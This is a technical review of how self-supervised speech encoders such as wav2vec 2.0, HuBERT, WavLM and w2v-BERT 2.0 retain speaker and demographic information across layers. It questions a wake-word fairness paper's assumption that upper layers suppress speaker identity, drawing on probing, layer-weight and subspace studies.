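# Speaker identity in the layers of self-supervised speech models, and whether demographic information reaches downstream tasks

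## The claim and the terms needed to test it

A speech encoder is a neural network that turns recorded speech into lists of numbers that other systems, such as transcription software or voice-controlled devices, can use. A self-supervised speech encoder learns to do this from recordings without transcripts. Its developers hide parts of each recording, train the network to predict something about the hidden parts, and then reuse the trained network for other tasks. wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and WavLM, which appeared in 2020 and 2021, are widely used examples.

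A speech recording contains the speaker's voice as well as words, and the voice gives clues to their sex, age and accent. Speech systems often make more errors for some groups of speakers than for others, so it matters how much information about the voice an encoder passes on and what the programs built on it do with that information.

In *OK Aura, Be Fair With Me*, López, Delgado-Santos and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the differences between speaker groups in wake-word detection without using demographic labels in training. A wake-word detector is the small, always-on program that switches a device on when somebody says a set phrase, in this case "OK Aura". Part of their approach rests on a hypothesis about large encoders. They write that earlier work showed that such encoders "suppress speaker identity in their upper layers", which are the processing stages nearest the output. Developers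 have also trained some encoders on more than 4 million hours of audio. The hypothesis is that these encoders may therefore hold representations that are robust across demographic groups, and could act as teachers for a small model that runs on the device.

This is a reasonable thing to try, and López and colleagues present it as a hypothesis. But it takes five steps to get from the premises to a fair wake-word detector, and any of them could fail while the others hold:

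1. The upper layers of a large encoder lose information about who is speaking.
2. A representation that has lost the speaker's identity has also lost the speaker's group (sex, age band, accent, ethnicity).
3. A representation without group information works equally well for every group.
4. More pre-training audio, and more varied audio, strengthens the effect.
5. A small "student" model trained to match a large "teacher" inherits the teacher's evenness across groups.

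### What evidence would bear on each step

Training a classifier to identify the speaker from each layer in turn would test whether the upper layers lose speaker identity, since its accuracy should then fall towards the top. López and colleagues word this claim more strongly than the review they cite for it. That review, *Self-Supervised Speech Representation Learning* (Mohamed, Lee and colleagues, 2022), reports that in a small WavLM model the lower layers encode the information needed to tell speakers apart, while higher layers encode speech sounds and meaning. This finding shows where speaker information is richest, but not how much remains in the higher layers. In the wake-word experiment, López and colleagues' teacher model combines all 24 layers of its encoder, so it could still get speaker information from the lower layers even if the top layers had lost it completely.

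The move from identity to group is weaker than it looks, and a little arithmetic shows why. Take 1,000 speakers, half of them women, and suppose a layer retains the speaker's sex and nothing else about the voice. A classifier that has to name the speaker can now choose among 500 people instead of 1,000, so it is right 0.2% of the time instead of 0.1%. On any graph that is a flat line along the floor. A classifier for sex, reading the same layer, is right every time. Only classifiers for the groups themselves can settle whether group information has gone. (The inference in the other direction is safer. If a layer identifies each of a set of known speakers, anybody with a list of those speakers can look up the group.)

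Missing group information doesn't guarantee equal performance either. Suppose speakers of two accents say "bit" and "bet" equally often, and the encoder gives "bit" in each accent the same vector as "bet" in the other. Real accents don't differ this neatly, though a New Zealander's "bet" sounds like "bit" to many outsiders. A classifier guessing the accent from one such vector can do no better than chance, because both accents produce the same two vectors in the same proportions. Yet a word recogniser trained on the first accent can get every word right in that accent while getting every word wrong in the second. If the encoder had kept the accent, the recogniser could have used it to tell the words apart. Testing for equal performance therefore requires error rates by group, on the same task and from the same encoder, and an accent probe can't replace them.

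Testing the effect of pre-training data would require encoders that differ only in their data, with error rates by group for each. Mohamed and colleagues report that pre-training on more domains improves an encoder's performance on domains absent from its pre-training data. A domain here is a kind of recording, such as audiobooks or telephone calls, and the improvement is an average over speakers. The figure of 4 million hours comes from *Seamless* (2023), Meta's paper on a speech translation system, which describes an encoder named w2v-BERT 2.0. Its developers raised its pre-training audio from 1 million to about 4.5 million hours in more than 143 languages, though they could estimate the number of languages only from the part of the audio that carries language information. The wake-word teacher contains this encoder. Google's Universal Speech Model used more audio, 12 million hours, but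 w2v-BERT 2.0 is still in use, since *DONDO* (2026) builds speech recognisers for African languages on it. Totals of hours and languages don't show how many speakers were recorded or which groups they came from. A million hours of Spanish could include very few people over seventy, or very few from the Canary Islands.

Testing whether a student model inherits its teacher's even performance across demographic groups requires comparing the same student trained with and without the teacher, group by group. In the kind of knowledge distillation López and colleagues use, the student learns to match the teacher's output probabilities and never receives its internal representation. Wake-word detection has only two such probabilities, for "wake word" and "anything else", so any evenness must reach the student through them. In their experiment it did so only in part, with smaller gaps for sex and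 age but a larger one for accent.

### From waveform to layers

Digital speech starts as a series of air-pressure measurements, or samples, usually 16,000 per second in this work. *wav2vec 2.0* (Baevski, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) describes a model that shortens this series with seven convolutional blocks, which are stacks of small sliding filters. The first block moves five samples at a time and the other six move two positions at a time, so successive outputs are 5 × 2⁶ = 320 samples, or 20 milliseconds, apart. Each output, called a frame, is a vector of numbers summarising about 25 milliseconds of sound. That is long enough to include two or three vibrations of a low voice, so pitch is available to the network from the start. A 1.5-second wake phrase becomes roughly 75 frames.

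The frames then pass through a stack of Transformer layers. Each layer keeps the same number of frames but computes a new vector for each one by mixing in information from all the other frames in the recording. By the middle of the stack, the vector for a frame in the vowel of "light" can reflect the rest of the word, the sentence around it, and any property of the voice that stays constant throughout the recording.

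In *HuBERT*, Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) built their encoder in three sizes that cover the usual range: 12 layers with 768 numbers per frame, 24 layers with 1,024, and 48 layers with 1,280. These have from 95 million to nearly a billion parameters. w2v-BERT 2.0 has about 600 million parameters and 24 Conformer layers, which add convolution to the Transformer design. When comparing studies, "upper" is meaningful only relative to a model's depth, because layer 10 is close to the top of a 12-layer encoder but in the bottom quarter of a 48-layer one.

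### Three training tasks, and what each does with the voice

wav2vec 2.0 learns from a multiple-choice task. During training, Baevski and colleagues mask about half of the frames, in stretches averaging 0.3 seconds, before the frames enter the Transformer. A separate module converts the original frames into discrete units, by choosing entries from two learned codebooks of 320 entries each. For every masked frame the network must pick out the true unit from a line-up of 101 candidates, and the 100 wrong ones come from other masked moments of the same recording. The loss for a masked frame *t* is

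$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, q_t)/\kappa)}{\sum_{\tilde{q}} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(c_t, \tilde{q})/\kappa)}$$

where $c_t$ is the vector at the top of the Transformer, $q_t$ is the true unit, the sum runs over all 101 candidates, sim is cosine similarity, and $\kappa$ is a constant.

The best theoretical reason to expect an encoder to discard information about the speaker's voice is that all 101 candidates come from the same person. If each contains the same trace of that person's voice, the trace raises every similarity by about the same amount, in both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction, so the loss hardly changes. *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning* (2019) makes this point about an earlier method, contrastive predictive coding, arguing that speaker information does not help when the distractors come from the same sequence,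 so training favours phonetic content. Mohamed and colleagues likewise write that such sampling biases the features towards "speaker invariance".

*Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2018), which introduced that earlier method, offers some experimental support. When the distractors came from other recordings by a mixture of speakers, a classifier trained on the resulting representation identified the right speech sound 57.3% of the time. When they came from other recordings by the same speaker, accuracy was 64.6%. A network that can rule out distractors by voice alone seems to learn less about speech sounds. But this experiment measured how much phonetic information the network gained, so it provides little evidence of how much information about the voice was lost.

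A training task that does not reward a model for encoding the speaker's voice does not necessarily penalize it for doing so. The loss applies only at the top layer, so the layers beneath can carry any information that helps produce the final output. Information about the voice may well help, because a child and a grown man produce the same vowel with different resonances, and some estimate of who is talking makes the vowel easier to identify.

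When Baevski and colleagues replaced the discrete units with the original continuous vectors, accuracy on the line-up task rose from 62% to 78%, but the speech recogniser they later built on the encoder got worse. They attribute this to the continuous vectors retaining details such as "speaker and background information" that make the task too easy. This is slightly at odds with the argument about same-speaker distractors, because a perfectly constant voice couldn't separate one moment of a recording from another. Anything that changes during the recording could, such as rising pitch, a breathy patch or a passing car. On that reading, the steady parts of a voice don't help wav2vec 2.0 with the task, and the discrete units filter out some of the changeable parts.

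To train HuBERT, Hsu and colleagues first run k-means clustering, a standard method for sorting vectors into a fixed number of groups, on simple acoustic features of the training audio. This gives each frame one of 100 labels. They mask stretches of frames and train the network to predict the labels of the masked ones, rather than to pick the true target from a set of distractors. They then cluster the network's own intermediate vectors into 500 groups and train again on the new labels. The labels are rough, but Hsu and colleagues argue that their consistency matters more than their correctness.

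This task never contrasts one moment of a recording with another from the same speaker, so the argument about wav2vec 2.0 does not apply. Whether the top layers need to represent the voice depends on the clusters. If men's and women's versions of a vowel share a label, the voice adds nothing to the target, and representing it in those layers does little to help prediction. If the versions get different labels, the network must track the voice to predict correctly. With only 100 labels for 960 hours of speech, each label must cover a lot of variation between voices, but the clustering algorithm groups similar sounds and isn't designed to merge different voices.

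*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) keeps HuBERT's task but mixes a second voice, or sometimes background noise, into 20% of the training recordings. The network still has to predict the labels of the original, clean recording. The added sound covers at most half of the recording, but the second voice can be the louder of the two, so the network can't rely on volume and has to identify the main speaker by who speaks for most of the recording. One stated aim is "the preservation of speaker identity", which is close to the opposite of what the wake-word hypothesis assumes about large encoders in general.

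To test whether the mixing achieved that aim, Chen and colleagues trained a version without it. Accuracy in naming the speaker barely changed, from 84.51% with mixing to 84.39% without. The error rate in diarization, the task of working out who spoke when, rose from 4.55% to 6.03%. So the mixing mostly trains the network to separate two simultaneous voices, and the network learns the information that identifies a single voice even without it. When they trained a model of the same size for longer, on 94,000 hours of more varied audio instead of 960, naming the speaker became easier.

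The wake-word teacher's encoder is w2v-BERT 2.0, which, according to *SeamlessM4T* (2023), combines contrastive learning, as in wav2vec 2.0, with masked prediction, as in HuBERT. Contrastive learning favors top layers that discard the constant features of a voice, and masked prediction may or may not do the same. Whether the top layers keep speaker information can't be deduced from the training task, so researchers measure it.

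### Probes, layer weights and error rates

The usual instrument is a linear probe, which *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced as a way to study what happens inside a network. The researcher freezes the encoder, so that its parameters no longer change, and runs labelled recordings through it. For each recording one takes the vectors from a single layer and averages them over time into one vector $\bar{h}$. The probe then computes a score for every possible answer:

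$$\text{scores} = W\bar{h} + b$$

Only $W$ and $b$ are trained. If the labels are speakers, the task is speaker identification. If they are accents or age bands, the probe measures how well group membership can be predicted. Repeating this at each layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth.

In the 2016 experiments, that curve rose steadily because the networks were classifiers whose last layer had to separate the same classes that the probe was trained to predict. A speech encoder does not have to separate speakers, so its curve can rise, fall or do both.

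A high score is good evidence that the information is present and easy to extract, although if each speaker used one microphone in one room, the probe may have partly learned to recognize the room. A low score is harder to interpret because a linear probe can only compute weighted sums, and the 2018 paper on contrastive predictive coding already noted that not all of the encoded information was linearly accessible. A fall in probe accuracy therefore shows that the speaker has become harder for a linear probe to identify, which is a weaker claim than the word "suppress" suggests. In the wake-word teacher, for example, the part that López and colleagues train on top of the frozen encoder includes an attention mechanism, which may be able to extract information that a linear probe would miss.

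Instead of choosing one layer, one can let training decide how to blend them. Yang, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Evaluation of Speech Foundation Models*, do this throughout their benchmark of speech encoders, SUPERB, and the wake-word teacher uses the same device. The blended vector for frame *t* is

$$\tilde{h}_t = \sum_{l=1}^{L} \alpha^l h_t^l$$

where $h_t^l$ is the vector from layer $l$ and the weights $\alpha^l$ are non-negative and sum to 1. Each task learns its own weights along with its own small classifier.

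Yang and colleagues compared the weights with the performance of each layer on its own and found that they do not match precisely, and that the largest weight does not always fall on the best layer. They conclude that the weights are unreliable for interpreting how information flows through an encoder. Chen and colleagues had used WavLM's weights to infer where speaker information is, so that a large weight on layer 4 for speaker identification, for example, would mean that layer 4 holds that information. The 2022 review summarises their interpretation, and the wake-word paper then cites it. The citation behind "suppress speaker identity" therefore depends on a method that later work advises against using for this purpose. The claim may still be true, but the evidence for it has to come from classifiers trained on one layer at a time.

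All of this assumes a frozen encoder. The alternative is fine-tuning, which trains the encoder further on labelled data for one task. To make a speech recogniser, for example, Baevski and colleagues add an output layer for characters, train only that layer for the first 10,000 updates, and then train the Transformer layers along with it. This changes the encoder, and Mohamed and colleagues report that fine-tuning for speech recognition alters the last two layers most. The wake-word teacher's encoder stays frozen, so results from fine-tuned encoders are only indirect evidence about it.

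Speech recognisers are scored by word error rate (WER), the number of substituted, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct transcript. If somebody says "turn the kitchen light off" and the system writes "turn a kitchen light", one of the five words is substituted and another is missing, so the WER is 40%.

A group gap is the difference in WER, or in accuracy, between groups of speakers on the same task. It can be measured in percentage points or as a ratio, and one measure can shrink while the other grows. Suppose a bigger encoder lowers one group's WER from 12% to 6% and another's from 8% to 3%. The gap narrows from 4 percentage points to 3, but the ratio of the first group's WER to the second's rises from 1.5 to 2.

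## Speaker recognition from each layer

The claim that large encoders suppress speaker identity in their upper layers can be traced through López and colleagues to one passage in the 2022 review by Mohamed and colleagues. The sentence closest to this claim is about a WavLM model with 95 million parameters, about a sixth of the size of the wake-word teacher's encoder. Other findings in the passage count against the claim. In BERTphone, a 12-layer encoder trained partly on labelled speech sounds, the layers that contributed to speaker recognition were 6, 9 and 12, the top layer. wav2vec 2.0 behaves rather like an autoencoder, a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Its middle layers become less similar to the acoustic input, and its final layers become more similar to it again. The review doesn't apply this finding to voices, but if the final layers regain acoustic information, they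 may well regain some information about the voice too.

In the original WavLM paper, Chen and colleagues compared the layer weights learned for each task. The bottom layers contributed most to speaker tasks in the 12-layer models, but the middle layers contributed most in the 24-layer models. The review reports only the 12-layer result, whereas the wake-word hypothesis is about very large models.

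### What a layer weight can show

A learned weight reflects how much one classifier relied on a layer when all the other layers were also available. Suppose layers 3 and 22 each identify every speaker perfectly, so that putting all the weight on either one gives no errors. The mixture that training settles on will depend on the starting point and on which layer is quicker to learn from, and once the errors are gone, changing the mixture can't improve accuracy. Layer 22 could therefore have a weight near zero even though it identifies every speaker perfectly.

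The size of a layer's values also matters, because large values can contribute a lot even with a small weight. Chen and colleagues corrected for this by normalising the weights, but this kind of correction doesn't help with redundancy between layers.

Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *Rethinking Leveraging Pre-Trained Multi-Layer Representations for Speaker Verification* that the usual weighted sum of layers favours low layers and neglects others. They replaced the fixed weights with weights that change from frame to frame, and the sum with a maximum, so that each number in the combined vector comes from the layer with the largest value there. They tested this on speaker verification, the task of deciding whether two recordings come from the same person. The standard score is the equal error rate (EER), the error rate at the threshold where a system accepts the wrong person as often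 as it rejects the right one. With WavLM Large frozen, the EER on the easiest of three VoxCeleb test lists fell from 1.35% to 0.78%, and with HuBERT Large it fell from 2.74% to 1.73%.

The ordinary blend was therefore missing useful information, though some of it may not be about the voice. In one recording that Kim and colleagues examined, the top layers were used mostly during consonants such as "f", "p" and "s". Those layers may have helped by indicating which speech sound was present, which makes two voices easier to compare. Much of the gain also came from taking the maximum instead of a sum. When the weights changed but the layers were still summed, the smaller WavLM did worse than with fixed weights (2.60% against 1.96%). A layer can help recognise speakers without encoding much about them, and a layer that encodes a great deal about them can still get no weight.

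### One layer at a time

Classifiers trained on a single layer avoid this problem. Chiu, Fung and colleagues (2025) made the widest comparison in *A Large-Scale Probing Analysis of Speaker-Specific Attributes in Self-Supervised Speech Representations*, probing every layer of 11 encoders. They averaged the frames of each recording into one vector and trained a network with one hidden layer of 500 units to identify the speaker from among 1,327. The recordings came from TextrolSpeech, a collection of English speech with a large share of audiobooks. For each encoder, they picked the best layer on a validation set of 23,603 utterances and scored that layer on 200 test utterances. Layer 0 here is the output of the convolutional blocks, before the first Transformer layer.

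| Encoder | Transformer layers | Best layer for speaker | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 Base | 12 | 3 | 84.3% | 84.5% |
| HuBERT Base | 12 | 0 | 76.8% | 75.0% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base | 12 | 0 | 81.3% | 84.0% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Base-Plus | 12 | 0 | 77.9% | 76.0% |
| WavLM Base | 12 | 0 | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| WavLM Base-Plus | 12 | 0 | 83.6% | 83.5% |
| wav2vec 2.0 Large | 24 | 19 | 96.0% | 96.5% |
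| HuBERT Large | 24 | 3 | 95.2% | 95.0% |
| UniSpeech-SAT Large | 24 | 4 | 96.5% | 96.5% |
| WavLM Large | 24 | 3 | 98.7% | 99.5% |
| HuBERT XLarge | 48 | 6 | 95.6% | 95.0% |

(UniSpeech-SAT is a relative of HuBERT whose developers added a training task aimed at telling speakers apart.)

The results for the small encoders support the review. In five of the six, the probe identified speakers better from the convolutional output than from any Transformer layer.

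All five large encoders yielded higher speaker-recognition accuracy than any of the small ones. At layer 3, WavLM Large matched five networks that other researchers had built specifically to recognise speakers, the best of which reached 98.4% on the validation set. Accuracy peaked in the lower layers for four of the five large encoders, as the review would suggest. But wav2vec 2.0 Large peaked at layer 19 of 24, and Chiu and colleagues report that in several Large and XLarge models accuracy fell at intermediate depths and rose again towards the top. They did not expect this, and they see it as a challenge to the consensus that final layers hold purely linguistic content.

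A shallow dip and recovery in the layer-by-layer curves could be noise. Chiu and colleagues draw these curves from the 200 test utterances, so each one changes accuracy by half a percentage point. Chance alone can shift a score by about 3 points in either direction at 95% accuracy, and by more than 5 at 80%. At least 1,127 of the 1,327 speakers don't occur in the test set at all. The choice of layer 19 for wav2vec 2.0 Large is much safer because it comes from the validation set, where chance shifts a score by well under a point. On both sets, recording conditions could also help identify speakers, since Chiu and colleagues divided training from validation by utterance and many utterances of one speaker probably share a microphone and a room.

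A different method gives some support for the recovery in WavLM Large. *What Do Self-Supervised Speech and Speaker Models Learn?* (Ashihara, Delcroix and colleagues, 2024) compared its layers with the output of two networks that had learned to represent speakers and little else. The measure, linear centred kernel alignment, is high when recordings that are close together in one representation are also close together in the other. Across 5,004 samples of celebrity speech, WavLM Large resembled the speaker networks in its early layers and again in layers 21 to 23. The learned weights for speaker identification were also high around those layers.

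This evidence is indirect, because two representations can resemble each other for reasons other than the speaker. Chiu and colleagues found that speaker networks of the same general type also carry a good deal of information about pitch and emotion. Still, layers 21 to 23 are near the top of WavLM Large's 24-layer encoder, and the resemblance would be hard to explain if the model had removed speaker information by then.

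How a probe is trained can matter as much as which layer it reads. Chiu and colleagues trained each probe for a single pass through the data in batches of 1,024, or about 200 updates. That is very few for a choice among 1,327 people, so their scores partly measure how quickly a small network can learn to identify the speaker. Chen and colleagues ran the speaker identification task of the SUPERB benchmark on two frozen encoders and report 84.5% for WavLM Base and 81.4% for HuBERT Base. Ashihara and colleagues ran the same task on the same frozen encoders and report much lower scores in the reverse order, 62.2% for WavLM Base and 66.6% for HuBERT Base. Because the encoders were identical, the difference presumably comes from how each team trained its classifier.

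### How far accuracy falls

The best layer says little about the worst one, and the word "suppress" is really about the worst one. *Where Does Timbre Hide?* (2026) gives accuracies for the final layer, using 12-layer encoders and two collections of Mandarin speech. On the first, AISHELL-1, the results are:

| Encoder | Best layer | Accuracy there | Accuracy at layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WavLM | 1 | 99.8% | 94.8% |
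| HuBERT | 5 | 99.5% | 95.3% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 1 | 99.3% | 95.0% |

WavLM's top layer still contains information about who is speaking. The probe identified the speaker correctly 19 times out of 20 at that layer, although it made 26 times as many mistakes there as at layer 1.

WavLM's accuracy fell more on AISHELL-3 than on AISHELL-1. On AISHELL-3, it was between 96.5% and 97.7% in layers 0 to 4 and around 76% in layers 9 to 12. The encoder is the same in both cases, so how much speaker information it seems to suppress depends heavily on the speakers and recordings in the test. On an easy test, accuracy may drop only slightly even when much of that information is lost, which may have happened on AISHELL-1.

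### Averages and single frames

All of these probes read an average over the whole utterance. To see what averaging does, suppose the vector for frame $t$ is the sum of a part $s$ that comes from the voice and stays constant, and a part $c_t$ that depends on the speech sound at that moment. The average over $T$ frames is then

$$\bar{h} = s + \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} c_t$$

Averaging the frames of a recording partly cancels the differences between speech sounds but preserves the speaker's voice, which is present throughout. A ten-second recording has about 500 frames. They aren't independent, since neighbouring frames tend to belong to the same sound, but the cancellation is still considerable. A probe on averages can therefore recognise speakers in a layer where a probe on single frames would do little better than chance. The 2022 review describes the same effect in an earlier type of encoder,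 whose features captured much of the speaker's identity when averaged over an utterance.

The appropriate kind of probe depends on the application. A wake-word detector classifies a clip of a second or two, so it can use dozens of frames, but a speech recogniser has to identify sounds from a few frames at a time.

The strongest evidence for suppression comes from single frames. Mukhtar Mohamed, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Orthogonality and isotropy of speaker and phonetic information in self-supervised speech representations*, trained linear classifiers to identify which of 40 audiobook readers was speaking from a single frame. (Mukhtar Mohamed is not the first author of the 2022 review.) They trained the classifiers on half of each reader's utterances and tested them on the other half. For comparison, they ran the same test on an untrained HuBERT network with random parameters.

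In the untrained network, accuracy rose with depth. Mukhtar Mohamed and colleagues suggest that this is because later layers mix in more of the surrounding recording, so each frame becomes something like an average of the whole. Accuracy was lower than in the untrained network in the later layers of wav2vec 2.0 and of data2vec, an encoder trained to predict the activations of a slowly changing copy of itself. This suggests that training made the speaker harder to identify in those layers, which could fairly be called suppression. The other encoders gave quite different curves, and accuracy varied far more between models for identifying speakers than for identifying speech sounds.

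Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, ran a very similar experiment on wav2vec 2.0 Base but got nearly the opposite result. They also used linear classifiers, single frames and audiobook readers (about 250). Speaker recognition accuracy rose to 73.3% at layer 3, fell to about 50% in layers 6 to 8, and then rose unevenly to 95.3% at layer 12, the highest of any layer. The probe for speech sounds reached only 58.7% at layer 12, compared with a peak of 76.4% at layer 9.

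The most likely explanation is that the two teams tested different networks. Mukhtar Mohamed and colleagues call their wav2vec 2.0 model "base-960h". Shen and colleagues list "wav2vec2-base-960h" as a model that its developers had fine-tuned for speech recognition. When Shen and colleagues probed a version fine-tuned for that task, speaker accuracy fell in the later layers instead of rising. Fine-tuning for transcription favours discarding speaker information, at least near the output. The match between the two models remains an inference, because "960h" could also refer to the 960 hours of audio in the original pre-training. The same doubt applies to the data2vec model, whose name has the same ending. If the inference is right, the low scores in the late layers come from speech recognisers and don't show that self-supervised training removes speaker information.

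The 95.3% may be too high. Shen and colleagues took up to 15 frames from each utterance and split them at random into training and test sets, balancing the sets only by speaker, so frames from one utterance could appear in both. A top-layer frame carries information about the entire recording, so the probe could have done well by recognising the recording rather than the speaker. But they tested the original and fine-tuned encoders the same way, so the difference between the two should still hold.

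*Analyzing the relationships between pretraining language, phonetic, tonal, and speaker information* (2025) probed wav2vec 2.0 models across several languages and found that speaker recognition accuracy always peaked in the early layers and sometimes peaked again in the final layer. Accuracy was no higher when the speech was in the language the model was pre-trained on.

*Phone and Speaker Spatial Organization in Self-Supervised Speech Representations* (Riera, Cerdeiro and colleagues, 2023) examines clustering by speaker without training a classifier. For each instance of a speech sound, it ranks all the other instances by distance and measures how far those from the same speaker come ahead of the rest. The score runs from 0.5, for no pattern, to 1, for perfect clustering by speaker. For wav2vec 2.0 Base, the score rose in the last layers. The method has no probe to train and no split between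 training and test frames, so neither can have caused the rise.

### The effect of the training task

In the same analysis, the speaker score declined with depth in HuBERT, WavLM and data2vec, but rose in the last layers of DeCoAR 2.0, as it did in wav2vec 2.0. DeCoAR 2.0 learns by reconstructing hidden parts of the spectrogram. Spectrograms differ from voice to voice, so the network has to recover information about the voice by its last layers. HuBERT and WavLM predict cluster labels, which can be much the same for different voices. Riera and colleagues conclude that the last layers are organised to suit the training target.

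Most of the evidence fits the theory that upper layers lose speaker information when training doesn't reward keeping it, but wav2vec 2.0 is an exception. It is trained to pick the correct target from candidates that all come from the same speaker, so keeping speaker information in its upper layers doesn't help with the task. Yet among widely used encoders, it is the one whose upper layers are most often found to contain a lot of speaker information. The lack of a reward for keeping this information evidently isn't enough to remove it.

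*Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025) attributes the difference between the two families to HuBERT's second round of training, which uses labels clustered from the model's own intermediate vectors. This is partly compatible with the argument of Riera and colleagues, because clustering again also changes the training target. Labels from the middle of a trained network probably follow speech sounds more closely, and voices less closely, than labels from raw acoustic features do.

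The review also describes an experiment in which researchers applied HuBERT's prediction loss to intermediate layers as well as the top one. The resulting encoder was better at recognising speech sounds, words and keywords, but worse at verifying speakers and working out who spoke when. So applying the prediction loss to a layer can remove speaker information from it, or at least make that information harder to use.

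### How much of a layer concerns the speaker

A layer can allow near-perfect speaker recognition even when the speaker accounts for very little of the variation in its vectors. For example, if 99% of the variation comes from speech sounds and 1% from the voice, in separate directions, a linear probe can still identify the speaker every time by using only the directions that carry the voice. Its accuracy would be the same if the proportions were reversed.

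Shen and colleagues designed their "encoding probe" to measure the proportions. An ordinary probe predicts the speaker from the vector. Theirs predicts the vector, using a description of the frame that includes its acoustic properties (such as pitch and loudness), the speech sound, the word, the grammar, and a code for the speaker. They then record how much of the variation in the vectors the prediction misses:

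$$\mathrm{UV} = \frac{SS_{\mathrm{res}}}{SS_{\mathrm{tot}}} = 1 - R^2$$

Here $SS_{\mathrm{tot}}$ is the total variation, $SS_{\mathrm{res}}$ is the variation left after the prediction, and UV stands for unexplained variance. Removing the speaker code from the description and refitting the prediction increases UV. This increase is the speaker's contribution beyond everything else in the description.

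The speaker's contribution was modest in wav2vec 2.0 Base. In every layer, removing the speaker code worsened the prediction less than removing the acoustic properties or the speech sound. The speaker contributed even less in the version fine-tuned for speech recognition, although an ordinary probe on its top layers could identify speakers at a rate above the baseline. Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a third version themselves to identify speakers. In that version, the prediction captured almost nothing without the speaker code from about layer 7 upwards, which shows that the method can detect a dominant speaker component when there is one.

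The ranking of speaker below acoustics and speech sounds calls for some caution. A feature can explain more just because its description contains more numbers. When Shen and colleagues cut their description of words from 100 numbers to 25, the average contribution of words dropped to 57% of its earlier value. The description of acoustics also includes pitch, which depends partly on the speaker, and anything that acoustics and speaker both explain is credited to neither. The comparison between the original encoder and the fine-tuned one is more reliable, because it uses the same description for both.

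*Where Does Timbre Hide?* tests a similar idea more simply, by training the speaker probe on only the 32 directions along which the vectors vary most. For WavLM on AISHELL-3, accuracy was still 95.8% at layer 0, but at layer 12 it was 62.7%, compared with about 76% for the full vector. More of the speaker information lies outside these 32 directions in the top layer than in layer 0.

Some encoders probably do "suppress" the speaker in the sense that speaker information becomes a smaller part of the representation towards the top layers. That could matter for a very simple program that relies on the largest differences between vectors. It doesn't protect against a trained classifier, which can amplify a small component as easily as a large one if doing so reduces its errors.

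### The encoder in the wake-word teacher

López and colleagues use w2v-BERT 2.0, an encoder not yet discussed here. Most research on speaker information in it concerns verification. Li, Cheng and Li (2025), in *Enhancing Speaker Verification with w2v-BERT 2.0 and Knowledge Distillation guided Structured Pruning*, say they were the first to apply it to that task. They froze the encoder, combined its layers using learned weights, much as the wake-word teacher does, and trained a speaker network on the result. The EER was 0.49% on the same VoxCeleb list that Kim and colleagues used. A larger version of that speaker network, using ordinary spectral features, has an EER of 0.87%.

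The weighted sum therefore contains ample information for telling unfamiliar speakers apart. Li and colleagues did slightly better by passing each layer through a small adapter and concatenating the outputs, which lowered the EER with a frozen encoder to 0.43%. They attribute the improvement to information that the weighted sum loses. Fine-tuning the encoder, with more training speakers and further calibration, reduced the EER to 0.12%, a record at the time. *Language-Invariant Multilingual Speaker Verification for the TidyVoice 2026 Challenge* (2026) uses the same design, with an adapter on every layer, for speakers who use more than one language.

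The module on top of the wake-word teacher's encoder has also been used for speaker recognition. López and colleagues call it multi-head factorized attention, and Kim and colleagues list a module of that name among the leading systems for speaker verification, with an EER of 0.49% on top of WavLM Large. In the teacher, the module is trained on wake-word labels and not to identify speakers, but its design can extract a speaker's identity from a stack of layers very well if that helps detect the wake word.

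These systems all combine the layers before they classify, so their results don't show which of w2v-BERT 2.0's 24 layers hold the speaker information. The low error rates could come entirely from the lowest layers. Results from wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, whose training tasks w2v-BERT 2.0 combines, don't settle the question either, because Chiu and colleagues' probes of the Large versions performed best at layers 19 and 3, respectively. To find out whether w2v-BERT 2.0's upper layers suppress speaker information, someone would have to train a probe on each of them, with separate recordings for training and testing.

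## How voice and speech sounds are arranged in the representation

A layer can hold a lot of information about the voice without the voice affecting a downstream task. Suppose each frame consisted of only two numbers, one that rises when the sound is a vowel and one that rises with the speaker's pitch. A vowel detector that uses only the first number gives men and women the same score, even though they are easy to tell apart by the second.

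Real encoders may keep different kinds of information in separate directions, though not in separate numbers like this. A linear classifier computes its score as $w^\top z$, where $z$ is the vector for a frame and $w$ is a list of weights. If changing the voice moves $z$ by $\Delta$, the score changes by $w^\top \Delta$, which is zero when $w$ and $\Delta$ are orthogonal (at right angles). If an encoder kept voices and speech sounds in orthogonal directions, the speaker's identity would not affect a linear classifier for speech sounds, even if the encoder didn't suppress it.

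### Finding the directions

Liu, Tang and Goldwater (2023), in *Self-supervised Predictive Coding Models Encode Speaker and Phonetic Information in Orthogonal Subspaces*, looked for this arrangement in recordings of 40 audiobook readers. They averaged all the frames from each reader, which gave 40 points that differ mainly by voice. They also averaged all the frames of each speech sound, which gave 39 points that differ mainly by sound.

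Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which a set of points spreads out most, then the direction of greatest spread at right angles to the first, and so on. Applying it to the two sets of averages gives a list of speaker directions and a list of sound directions. Liu and colleagues compared these lists in older recurrent encoders that learn by predicting upcoming frames. The largest, CPC-big, uses contrastive predictive coding and represents each frame with 512 numbers.

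In CPC-big, the absolute cosine of the angle between each of the top 20 speaker directions and its most similar sound direction averaged 0.13 and never exceeded 0.26. This measure is 0 for orthogonal directions and 1 for parallel ones.

This score is low, but almost any two directions in a 512-dimensional space are nearly orthogonal. Random directions would score about 0.1 on the same test, so the speaker and sound directions are about as unrelated as two random directions.

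Liu and colleagues also averaged the frames for every combination of reader and speech sound, and examined the 13 directions along which these averages varied most. Ten aligned only with sound directions, one only with a speaker direction, and two with both. Those two separated men from women and also carried some information about speech sounds, so the clearest exception to orthogonality involved a demographic trait.

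### Removing the speaker directions

If the two kinds of information are orthogonal, it should be possible to delete one and keep the other. For a speaker direction $v$ of length 1, Liu and colleagues replaced each frame's vector $z$ with

$$z' = z - (z^\top v)\,v$$

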